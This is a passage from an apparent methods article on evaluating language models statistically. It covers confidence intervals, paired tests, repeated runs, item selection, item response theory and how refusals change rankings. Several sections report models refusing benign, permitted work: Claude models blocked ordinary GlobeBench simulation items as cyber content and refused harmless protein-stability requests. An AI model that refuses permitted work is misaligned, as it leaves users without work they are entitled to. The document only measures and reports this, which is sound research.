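For Alder this gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. If Alder had answered all 20 items, the interval would have had no width at all, as if 20 answers had removed all doubt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Miller had recommended the formula for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. For small tests they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

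(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Alder, p is 0.9 and n is 20, so the interval is (0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. For Birch, it is (0.746 ± 0.230) ÷ 1.192, or about 43% to 82%. The Wilson interval always stays within 0% to 100%, and it still has a width above zero when every result is the same. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely also gives 70% to 97% for Alder.

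A model that refuses none of 20 items could still have a true refusal rate of about 14%, at the usual one-sided 95% standard. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no refusals in 20 independent items is (1 − r)²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. To bring that bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 items without a refusal.

These intervals depend on Miller's assumption that the items are a random sample, but nobody draws test items at random from all possible requests. The 15 specialists who wrote the BioTIER prompts had particular backgrounds and instructions, so an interval for BioTIER describes, at best, prompts that similar specialists might have written under the same instructions, rather than what biologists in general ask chatbots.

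### Comparing two models item by item

The intervals for Alder and Birch overlap between 70% and 82%, but this doesn't settle whether the models differ. Both models received the same items, and some items are more likely to bring a refusal from any model. Comparing the models item by item cancels much of this shared variation. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between two average scores is

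(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) ÷ n

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to refuse the same items. If the two variances are equal and the results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's own example puts the reduction at one third, which seems to be an arithmetic slip: subtracting twice 1/24 from 1/6 leaves 1/12, not 1/9.) Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated the benefit for 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard. The paired design typically needed 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one to detect the same gap.

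McNemar's test is the usual paired method for yes-or-no results. It uses only the items on which the models differ, because an item that both models answered, or both refused, gives no information about which is stricter. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a language model for Yiddish, describes the exact version. Let b be the number of items that only Birch refused and c the number that only Alder refused. If neither model is stricter, each of these b + c items is equally likely to have been refused by either model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction.

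If the models differ on five items and Birch refused all five, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With six such items it is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031, which is significant.

The totals of 18 and 13 don't show how many items the models differed on. There are three possibilities:

| Only Birch refused | Only Alder refused | Both refused | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
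| 5 items | 0 items | 2 items | 0.0625 |
| 6 items | 1 item | 1 item | 0.125 |
| 7 items | 2 items | 0 items | 0.180 |

None of the p-values is below 0.05, and neither is the one for the original test, in which Alder answered 17 items and Birch 12. A gap of 25 percentage points on 20 items is therefore never significant by this test.

A test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Suppose that Alder answers and Birch refuses a quarter of all possible items, and that Alder never refuses an item that Birch answers. A 25-point gap is easiest to detect in this case. To get a result below 0.05, the evaluator needs at least six items on which the models differ, and a random set of 20 will contain that many only 38% of the time. With 30 items the chance rises to about 80%. A result above 0.05 on 20 items is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equally strict.

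Readers often can't do a paired test because the evaluator has published only totals. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, uses unpaired methods in that case. When two models are tested on n items each and both rates are near 50%, the 95% interval for an unpaired difference extends 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n) to either side. Kotawala also calculates that for an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.80 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

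| Items per model | Half-width of the 95% interval | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 40 | 22 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points |

Halving either figure takes four times as many items. Pairing the two models' results by item reduces both figures by about 30% if those results have a correlation of 0.5. The figures for 20 items are rough because they rely on the normal distribution.

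At this size, the choice of formula can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. For totals of 18 and 13, the normal formula puts the difference between 0.3 and 49.7 points, which just excludes zero. An interval built from the two Wilson intervals, a method that Bowyer and colleagues describe as better but harder to apply, runs from about −1 to 48 points, which includes zero. Much larger tests can have the same problem. Kotawala found a leaderboard gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions that was significant by the approximate version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not by the exact version (p = 0.054). An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results and publish the result for every item, so that readers can check the analysis.

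### Why repeated calls do not replace items

Evaluators can always get more data by sending the same items again. The positive controls of Weidener and colleagues consist of 15 prompts, each sent five times to each model. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the published Wilson interval for each is 95.1% to 100%. That interval treats the 75 calls as independent. When every result is a refusal, the lower end simplifies to

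n ÷ (n + 1.96²)

which is 75 ÷ 78.84, or 95.1%. If only the 15 prompts count, it is 15 ÷ 18.84, or 79.6%. The researchers had set their mark at 95%. With n = 75 even the lower end of the interval clears it, and with n = 15 it falls far short.

Repeating a prompt adds less information when the model's results on it are more alike. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 1 if repeats always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than results on different prompts. Five runs of 15 prompts give about as much information as 75 ÷ (1 + 4ρ) independent results: 15 if ρ is 1, 25 if it is 0.5, and 75 if it is 0. If a model refuses all 75 times, its results don't vary, so nobody can estimate ρ from them. In that case, 79.6% is the cautious figure for a claim about new prompts.

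*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two sources of variation. The "data variance" comes from which items happen to be in the test, and the "prediction variance" from the model answering the same item differently on different tries. With N items and K runs of each, the variance of the average is

(data variance + prediction variance ÷ K) ÷ N

More runs reduce only the prediction variance, while more items reduce both. Suppose Birch refuses half of all possible items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The data variance is then 0.16 and the prediction variance 0.09. If the evaluator sends 20 items five times each, three different intervals are possible:

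| What the interval describes | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More calls with these 20 items | √(0.09 ÷ 100) | 6 points |
| Neither, because it treats all 100 calls as independent | √(0.25 ÷ 100) | 10 points |
| New items of the same kind | √((0.16 + 0.09 ÷ 5) ÷ 20) | 18 points |

If the evaluator had used the 100 calls on 100 different items, the interval for new items would have been ±10 points instead of ±18.

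Using the interval in the middle row is a common mistake. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern in real data from 16 models and 99 programming problems. Pooling the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. On those problems, even unlimited repeats could narrow a model's interval for new problems by at most 23%, and by at most 14% for the typical model.

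The interval for more calls is the right one for some purposes. A hospital that sends the same 20 standard prompts every day wants to know how often those prompts will fail, and it can estimate this directly by repeating them. The interval applies only while conditions stay the same, so it may not hold if the provider changes the model or its filters. An evaluator needs the wider interval to make a claim about prompts that nobody has written yet.

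Repeats can distort a paired comparison even more. Suppose Birch refuses two items on all five runs, Alder answers both every time, and the models agree on everything else. Counting runs gives ten differences in one direction and a p-value of 0.002, while counting items gives two differences and a p-value of 0.5. When Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, 112 runs changed from no refusal to refusal and one changed the other way. When the majority result for each prompt is used instead, 23 prompts changed to refusal and none changed the other way. Their published test uses the runs, which exaggerates the evidence. Their conclusion still holds, because a 23-to-0 split would happen by chance only about once in four million tries.

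Near-duplicate items cause a milder form of the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, a test with many versions of each school mathematics question, generated from a template by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, sometimes from 100 templates and sometimes from fewer, and recorded how much one model's score varied between draws.

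| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | How often a standard 95% interval was right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals in the bottom row miss the true value half the time because they are no wider than those in the top row. With an intraclass correlation of 0.74, ten versions of each of ten templates give as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13 unrelated problems. Qiu estimates a much lower correlation, about 0.04, for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Even then, 40 tasks from just two projects give only as much information as about 26 random tasks. RefusalBench has 141 prompts but only 47 underlying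 tasks, so its effective size for an overall refusal rate is probably between 47 and 141.

### Rankings of many models

Comparing more than two models makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 0.05 level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ.

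The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs. In the simulation, it reduced the false alarms to about 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did after it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences harder to establish when the shared set is small. Six models make 15 pairs, so each pair needs a p-value no higher than 0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.0033. In the exact McNemar test, this takes at least ten items on which the two models differ, even if they all differ in the same direction. With 20 shared items, one model would have to refuse at least ten that the other answers. The 52 models in BioTIER make 1,326 pairs, which raises the minimum to 16 items. An evaluator who names one comparison in advance, such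 as Alder against Birch, doesn't have to correct for all the others, but one who picks the most striking pair from a finished table does.

Even large tests often can't separate neighbours in a ranking. Kotawala examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were "unresolved", meaning the test has too few questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. The count rises to six after allowing for the grouping of questions into subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 unrelated questions would be enough to detect. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects, which raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. Zhou and Wen found that 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs in their programming test were unresolved.

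Averaging several tests reduces the uncertainty, but by less than the total number of items suggests. Suppose a model scores 50% on every part of the Artificial Analysis index, each item is simply right or wrong, and repeats add no information. The 95% interval for the whole index would then be about 3.4 points either way, with 98% of the variance coming from the six small parts and very little from the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. This estimate is rough because some parts use finer scores and repeats help a little, but it suggests that a lead of one or two index points may disappear with a new set of items.

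A table of refusal rates would be less misleading if it gave the same rank, or a range of ranks, to models that the test can't distinguish. On tests that grade answers, refusals can also reduce the number of items that two models both attempted, which makes their order even less certain.

### How the choice of items affects the result

An interval describes random variation in which items end up in a test, but it doesn't account for the evaluator's reasons for choosing them. The mix of topics, for example, can change which model looks stricter. Across all three risk levels in RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the prompts that asked for bioinformatics scripts, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused just under half. On the whole test, GPT-5.5 refused less often than Opus 4.6 (65.8% versus 75.0%). Scripting tasks make up 11% of the test. If they made up about a quarter and the other topics kept their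 proportions, the two models would tie, and with a larger share GPT-5.5 would look stricter. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a laboratory that mostly writes scripts.

Some topics also have too few prompts to support any conclusion. The four Claude models refused benign requests to make a protein more stable 60 out of 60 times, but those results come from three prompts, so Weidener and colleagues treat their findings on this topic as exploratory.

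Selecting items by how models responded to them can seriously bias a comparison. Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, are equally strict. Each would refuse 20 of 100 candidate items, and both would refuse five of the same ones. If the evaluator builds a test from the 20 items that Alder refused, Alder's refusal rate is 100% and Birch's is 25%. If the evaluator instead keeps the 35 items that at least one model refused, both rates are 57%. That comparison is fair, but 57% greatly overstates the 20% of candidate items that each model refuses.

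Test developers often choose questions that models fail, because a test that every model passes can't tell models apart. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a question only if at most three of five chosen models had answered it correctly. Those five models could therefore average no more than 60% on the accepted questions during screening, however good they were at mathematics.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used the same approach to study errors on tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. They built the test in stages:

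1. They wrote starting prompts and kept one only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries.
2. For each starting prompt they wrote four variants, with changes such as new names or a different layout. A variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven.
3. Four people attempted each of the 315 starting prompts that had a full set of variants. The researchers kept those that at least three people solved.
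4. They removed ambiguous or faulty prompts and cut each group to four. This left 136 families with 544 prompts.

The researchers then ran 18 models six times on every prompt. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The main measure is stricter because it estimates how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. A prompt that a model answers correctly in five of six runs contributes only a third, because only five of the 15 possible groups of four runs exclude the failure. Repeats are essential because the claim is about consistency from call to call. An evaluator could measure refusals the same way to estimate how often a long automated job would finish.

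Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures reliability on tasks chosen to expose blind spots, not on everyday requests, so a score of 97% doesn't imply that a model gets 3% of ordinary simple questions wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so those models' mistakes didn't affect the first two stages. But the researchers used results from the evaluated models in the fourth stage, when they looked for faulty prompts and chose which variant to drop. The panel of seven contained three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the test may also be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took three of the top four places.

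The human results show the same effect in the other direction. People solved 80.3% of the starting prompts before the third stage and 90.8% of the prompts in the final test. The final test includes only prompts that at least three of the four people solved, so the second figure could not have been below 75%. A new group of people would probably do a little worse than 90.8%.

Kelly and colleagues use the family, not the prompt or the run, as their statistical unit. Most of the models solved at least one prompt in every family, and the Wilson interval for this result is 97.3% to 100%, based on 136 families. If they had counted the 544 prompts instead, the lower bound would have been 99.3%. The prompts within a family were less alike than the versions in GSM-Symbolic. For the 12 best models, the intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20, so the 544 prompts give about as much information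 as 340 to 430 unrelated ones.

Someone who can afford only 20 calls to a closed model should draw the items at random, or at random within each topic, before looking at any model's results. Choosing items that open models refused would make the comparison depend on those models' particular patterns of refusal.

### Linking different sets of items

Two models that ran on different items can sometimes still be compared through item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model a strictness θ and each item a resistance z, which is high for items that few models refuse. The probability that a model refuses an item is

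p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Suppose Alder refuses half of a set of items with z = 0, and Birch refuses half of another set with z = 1. The refusal rates are equal, but θ is 0 for Alder and 1 for Birch, so Birch is the stricter model. The formula predicts that Alder would refuse only 27% of Birch's items.

The calculation works only if something connects the two sets, such as items that appear in both or other models that ran on both. Without a connection, adding 1 to every θ and z in one set would not change how well the formula fits the results, so the two models' θ values would not be comparable.

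Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page fits a Rasch model to a real refusal test, with 81 language models and 400 harmful requests. In this version, a high θ means a language model's replies tend to be safe. The lab fitted the Rasch model to 80% of the 32,400 results and predicted the rest. The formula gave a random safe reply a higher probability of being safe than a random unsafe one about 92% of the time. This is a good fit, but the task was easier than linking two sets because the lab held back results at random and still had about 320 results for each language model and about 65 for each item. One of the 81 language models has no finite θ because it got the same result on every item. The same would happen to any language model that refused none of 20 items.

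Linking also depends on several assumptions that refusals may violate:

- A single scale has to describe strictness, so that the items one model is most likely to refuse are also the ones other models are most likely to refuse. In RefusalBench, the refusals of DeepSeek R1 correlate negatively with those of all four Claude models, at −0.23 to −0.33. No single scale can describe both.
- Results must be independent once θ and z are known. A filter that blocks a whole topic breaks this assumption, because its decisions on similar items go together.
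- Each item's z must be the same for every model and must not change between tests. An update to a provider's filters could make one topic much more likely to bring a refusal from that provider's models alone.
- In the Rasch model, every item separates strict models from permissive ones equally well. The two-parameter version drops this assumption by giving each item a second number, its discrimination, but needs more data.

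Kelly and colleagues used the two-parameter version to choose which prompts to publish. They fitted it to 84,864 results, grouped the starting prompts by topic and difficulty, and took the prompts with the highest discrimination from each group. Scores on the 28 families they chose rank the models almost as the full test does, with a correlation of 0.97. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the 28 families are also in the full test. Prompts with high discrimination tend to exaggerate the gaps between models, so a score on the public prompts should not go in the same table as a score on the full set.

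Item response theory can correct for one set of items being harder than another, but it can't make up for a lack of data. If a model refuses 10 of 20 items with z = 0, its estimated θ is 0, with a 95% interval of about −0.88 to 0.88. That interval corresponds to a refusal rate of 29% to 71% on those items, close to the 30% to 70% from the Wilson formula.

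## How the scoring of refusals changes a ranking

When an evaluator grades what models write, a refusal leaves nothing to grade. The evaluator can count the item as wrong, exclude it, or substitute another model's answer. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, and the choice can decide which model ranks first.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose a model takes a test of n items, refuses r of them and answers c correctly. An evaluator can score these results in at least five ways.

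| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure scoring | c ÷ n | How often does someone who sends one of these items get a correct answer from this model? |
| Exclusion | c ÷ (n − r) | When the model answers, how often is it right? |
| Shared answered items | Correct answers ÷ items, counting only items that every model answered | Which model does better where all of them answer? |
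| Fallback included | (c + f) ÷ n, where f is the number of refused items that a second model gets right | How often does a customer of the whole service get a correct answer? |
| Range | From c ÷ n to (c + r) ÷ n | What might the model score if it answered everything? |

The lower end of the range assumes that the model would have got every refused item wrong, and the upper end that it would have got every one right.

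In a hypothetical test of 100 graded questions, Birch refuses 40 and gets 48 of the other 60 right. Alder answers all 100 and gets 70 right, including 50 of the 60 that Birch answered. Under the fallback rule, a backup model answers the 40 questions Birch refused and gets 26 right.

| Rule | Birch | Alder | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure scoring | 48% | 70% | Alder |
| Exclusion | 80% | 70% | Birch |
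| Shared answered items | 80% | 83% | Alder |
| Fallback included | 74% | 70% | Birch, with help |
| Range | 48% to 88% | 70% | Undecided |

Birch leads under exclusion because the two models are scored on different questions. Birch's score leaves out the 40 questions it refused, while Alder's includes them. Alder got only 20 of those 40 right, so they were harder, at least for Alder. On the 60 questions that both models answered, Alder is ahead by two, which could easily be chance.

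Either model could rank higher within this range. To overtake Alder, Birch would have to get 23 of the 40 questions it refused right, or 57.5%. That is less than the 80% it scored on the questions it answered, but more than the 50% Alder scored on the ones Birch refused.

A little algebra shows when the choice of rule is worth arguing about:

exclusion score − failure score = exclusion score × refusal rate

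For Birch this is 80% × 40%, or 32 points, the difference between 48% and 80%. Switching between these two rules therefore never changes a model's score by more than its refusal rate, and the range is exactly as wide as the refusal rate. If a model refuses 1% of the items and trails by ten points, none of the five rules will put it ahead.

### Credit for refusing

A refusal may be the right answer in a safety test, but in a capability test it can at best be neutral. A model earns credit for refusing BioTIER's high-risk prompts but would earn none for refusing the same questions in a biology exam. A strict filter can therefore raise a model's safety score and lower its capability score.

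Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to interpret because a low score seems reassuring. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. They found no common protocol for handling refusals, and five of the seven academic studies behind the tests don't mention them. They first scored refusals as zero, which describes the models as deployed, and then repeated the analysis without refusals, which describes the models when they attempt the task.

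Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, and last or second to last on all three reliable tests of manipulation. One of those three is MakeMeSay, in which a model has to trick another into saying a codeword. Fable 5.1 refused every game. Scoring refusals as zero gives it the lowest possible score, while excluding them removes it from the MakeMeSay ranking because it has no results to average.

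How refusals are scored also affects how well the tests seem to agree. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25 with refusals counted as zeros and 0.34 with refusals excluded, where 1 means identical rankings. Excluding Fable 5.1's refusals in MakeMeSay accounted for more than half of the increase. Fable 5.1's zero in that test isn't evidence that the model can't manipulate people.

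Excluding open refusals doesn't completely separate ability from willingness, because models also refuse indirectly. In another test, each model had to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim instead of defending it in 64% of its paragraphs. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that did support the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. As with excluding open refusals, this could overstate the model's skill, because it may have argued mainly for the claims that were easiest to defend.

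### Refused items as missing data

Exclusion would be fair if refusals struck at random. If a faulty connection lost one answer in ten regardless of what the question said, the remaining answers would still be a fair sample of the test, only a smaller one. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the item or the answer. The faulty connection is an example.
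- Data are missing at random when the chance depends only on something the evaluator has recorded. A filter might block half of all chemistry questions without regard to which ones. The answered chemistry questions would then still represent the blocked ones.
- Data are missing not at random when the chance depends on the unseen result, even after allowing for everything recorded. A filter might block the most detailed chemistry questions, which are also the hardest.

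*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three in tables of results from many models. It lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as a cause of the first kind, but also mentions items that trigger safety mechanisms as a cause of the third. Most refusals seem closer to the third kind, because a safety classifier, unlike a rate limit, reacts to the content of a prompt.

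Refusals cluster by topic. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges on four tasks: checking facts, rating summaries, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two answers. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the relevance prompts and none of the others, probably because the relevance passages come from a collection of research on COVID-19. Leaving out the refusals would limit Claude Sonnet's relevance score to the COVID-19 passages that its safeguards let through.

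### Weighting and modelling

An evaluator who knows what the refusals depend on can partly correct for them. The simpler method is weighting, in which the evaluator scores the answered items within each topic, then averages the topic scores, weighting each by the topic's share of the full test. If a model answered only a fifth of the chemistry questions, those answers would count for all of chemistry.

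This works if the data are missing at random within each topic, so that the answered chemistry questions, for example, are about as hard as the refused ones. It also requires some answers in every topic, and a fair number for a stable result. No weighting could recover a MakeMeSay score for Fable 5.1.

Modelling uses the other models' results to estimate how hard the refused questions are. On the 60 shared questions, Birch got 48 right and 12 wrong, which is odds of 4, and Alder got 50 right and 10 wrong, which is odds of 5, so Birch's odds were 0.8 times Alder's. On the 40 questions Birch refused, Alder got 20 right and 20 wrong, which is odds of 1. If the same ratio held there, Birch's odds would be 0.8, a success rate of 44%, or about 18 questions. Birch's estimated score on the whole test would then be about 66%, well below the 80% it gets when refusals are excluded and a little below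 Alder's 70%. Item response theory makes this kind of estimate for each question separately.

This assumes that Birch's disadvantage is the same on the refused topics as on the others. That may well be false, because developers have the most reason to filter topics on which a model is dangerously good.

Some tests have no wrong answers, so a refusal can't be scored as a failure. *GYROval* (2026) measures the cultural values that models express when they choose between two options. Its main analysis leaves out refusals and unreadable answers, and the paper reports how many there were. A second version fills each gap with the most common response to that item. This assumes that a model that declined would have agreed with the majority, which is doubtful for a question about values. Still, comparing the two versions shows whether the findings change when the gaps are filled. Varying other analysis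 choices as well gives 48 versions in total.

### "I don't know"

A model may also abstain because it isn't sure of the answer. It would probably have got many of those items wrong, so its score with every item answered is likely to lie towards the lower end of the range. A policy refusal doesn't support the same inference, because a filter can block a question that the model could answer correctly.

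The right score for an abstention depends on what the test is for. Muhamed and colleagues gave each model flawed documents and told it to answer or return a code for the flaw. A code that matches the known flaw counts as correct, so the test rewards a model for noticing that the documents don't support an answer.

*JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, does the opposite and counts every non-answer as wrong. It argues that an exam measures correct answers, and that a model shouldn't be able to raise its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. One experiment removes the pictures from questions that had them. Models from the GPT-5 family occasionally responded with an empty answer and a note that the figure was missing, which is sensible but still scores zero. A separate check makes the models guess, to find out whether they were uncertain or only overcautious.

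Some exams subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above p ÷ (1 + p). If Birch's refusals count as blanks, Birch scores 48 − 12p and Alder scores 70 − 30p. Alder leads by 40 points to 36 with a penalty of 1 point, and Birch leads by 24 to 10 with a penalty of 2.

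A rule that penalises wrong answers more than refusals rewards good judgement when a model abstains because it is unsure. But if a filter blocked Birch's 40 questions because they mentioned computer viruses, the rule would reward Birch for avoiding mistakes it might never have made. An evaluator who wants to penalise wrong answers should therefore record abstentions and policy refusals separately, using the stop reason and, for written refusals, the reason stated in the text.

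### GlobeBench

These choices affect much of the results table in *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of how well language models can simulate software environments. Developers could use such simulations to train AI agents. Each of the 1,632 items records an agent's actions in, for example, a file system, a business database or a text game, and the model has to predict what the environment will return after one more action. The researchers got the correct answer by running that action in the real environment.

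All 3,696 refusals came from four of the 20 models, all of them Claude models. Anthropic's stated reason for 99.4% of the refusals was a restriction on harmful cyber content, although the items only simulate ordinary systems. Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber classifiers can also block harmless work such as general IT administration.

Saban and colleagues score refusals as failures because nobody can train an agent on a simulator that refuses to respond. They also report what the four models would score with refusals left out. The upper bounds below follow from their counts. For Claude Opus 5.5, the calculation is (430 + 675) ÷ 1,632.

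| Model | Refused | Passed | Refusals as failures | Refusals excluded | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 809 | 49.57% (1st) | 49.57% (1st) | 49.57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 430 | 26.35% (3rd) | 44.93% (2nd) | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 353 | 21.63% (10th) | 36.62% (5th) | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 260 | 15.93% (13th) | 44.22% (3rd) | 79.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 119 | 7.29% (18th) | 36.84% (4th) | 87.5% |

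Excluding refusals would move the four Claude models into second to fifth place. Saban and colleagues don't rank them that way, and they warn against comparing the resulting rates with other models' scores, because each rate depends on which items the model answered.

The scoring rule also affects whether a model family appears to have improved. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with no refusals, scored 20.04%. Its successor, Opus 5, scored lower when refusals counted as failures and more than twice as high when they were excluded. On this test, Opus 4.8 was the better choice of the two for someone who needs a simulator today, but failure scoring would mislead someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's models are improving at the task.

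The upper bounds are high because they count every refused item as a pass, and they are highest for the models that answered the fewest items. Fable 5's score could be anywhere from 7% to 88%, so we can infer almost nothing about its ability. Opus 5.5's range, from 26% to 68%, includes Astra's 49.57%, so based on the published results, Opus 5.5 could be the better simulator. To overtake Astra, though, it would have to pass at least 380 of the 675 items it refused, or 56%, and it passed only 45% of the items it answered.

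These bounds use the reported count of refusals, which may be too low. Saban and colleagues count a refusal only when the provider's filter stops the response. Opus 5.5 also declined some questions in prose, and the grader marks those answers wrong. If they are really refusals, the upper bound should be somewhat higher.

Under the rule about shared answered items, the four Claude models can be compared on at most 323 items, or 20% of the test, because Fable 5 answered only that many. They share at least four, because all 20 models solved the same four items. A set of 323 would be enough for a rough comparison, but it would include only the items least likely to trigger Fable 5's filters.

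For Astra and Opus 5.5 alone, the shared set is much larger. There are 957 items that Opus 5.5 didn't refuse, and it passed 430 of them. The paper doesn't give Astra's score on those 957, but we can estimate it from Astra's results by domain. If Astra passed the items Opus 5.5 refused at the same rate as all items in the same domain, it passed about 330 of them. That leaves about 480 passes on the other 957, or 50%, against 45% for Opus 5.5. Astra is therefore probably ahead on the shared items too. The researchers have released every model's answers, so readers can calculate the exact score.

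### What weighting does to the GlobeBench scores

Refusals in GlobeBench vary with the subject and difficulty of the items. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 items about code but only 11 of the 334 about games. Opus 5 refused 41% of the items in which the deciding event lay within the last 40 turns, and 73% of those in which it lay further back. The items with earlier deciding events are much harder. The 20 models together passed 11% of them, compared with 42% of the others. Because Opus 5 refused a larger share of the hard items, it gained an advantage when refused items were excluded from the score.

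The published percentages contain enough detail to weight two of the models by this distance. The counts here are rounded reconstructions.

| Items | Opus 5.5: passed ÷ not refused | Opus 5: passed ÷ not refused | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 40 turns | 220 ÷ 249 = 88% | 162 ÷ 242 = 67% | 25% |
| Beyond 40 turns | 195 ÷ 687 = 28% | 92 ÷ 327 = 28% | 73% |
| No distance defined | 15 ÷ 21 = 71% | 6 ÷ 19 = 32% | 2% |
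| Exclusion score | 44.9% | 44.2% | |
| Weighted score | 44% | 38% | |

When refusals are excluded, the two models look equally good. With weighting, Opus 5.5 leads by about six points, because it is much better on the nearer items and no worse on the distant ones. Weighting by domain instead lowers Opus 5.5 only to about 43%, but lowers Fable 5.1 from 36.6% to about 33%, because Fable 5.1 had avoided most of the code.

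The correction depends on how the items are grouped, and neither grouping captures what the classifier reacted to. Anthropic gives only a policy area as the reason for a block, so Saban and colleagues couldn't tell which part of an item triggered it. If the blocked code items were harder than those that weren't blocked, even the weighted scores are too high.

A small number of empty or failed results can also change a ranking. Fable 5.1 returned 82 of them, nearly all after using its full allowance of 65,536 tokens. When refusals are excluded, Fable 5.1 scores 36.6% and Fable 5 scores 36.8%. Excluding the 82 results as well would raise Fable 5.1 to 40.0% and put it ahead. Counting them as failures seems fairer here, because they came almost entirely from the longest and hardest items, and a model that can't finish within a generous limit has failed at the task.

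### Closed against open-weight models in GlobeBench

Saban and colleagues also compare the 12 closed models with the six open-weight ones, leaving out two specialised simulators. The closed models passed 23.5% of the items and the open-weight models 15.3%. All the refusals came from closed models, so the size of the gap depends on how refusals are scored.

| How the refusals count | Closed | Open-weight | Gap |
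|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 23.5% | 15.3% | 8 points |
| Four refusing models left out | 26.4% | 15.3% | 11 points |
| Refusals excluded | 29.0% | 15.3% | 14 points |
| Upper bound | 42.4% | 15.3% | 27 points |

For this selection of models, the closed models lead under all four scoring rules. The published gap of eight points is the smallest of the four. It is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants a working simulator, but it may understate the closed models' lead in ability. Five of the 12 closed models are Claude models, so the averages also depend heavily on one company. A group with fewer Claude models would have had fewer refusals and probably a higher score.

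Saban and colleagues note that the best open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 Max, ranks fourth. If refusals were excluded, it would rank seventh, and the models above it would include four that answered between a fifth and three fifths of the test.

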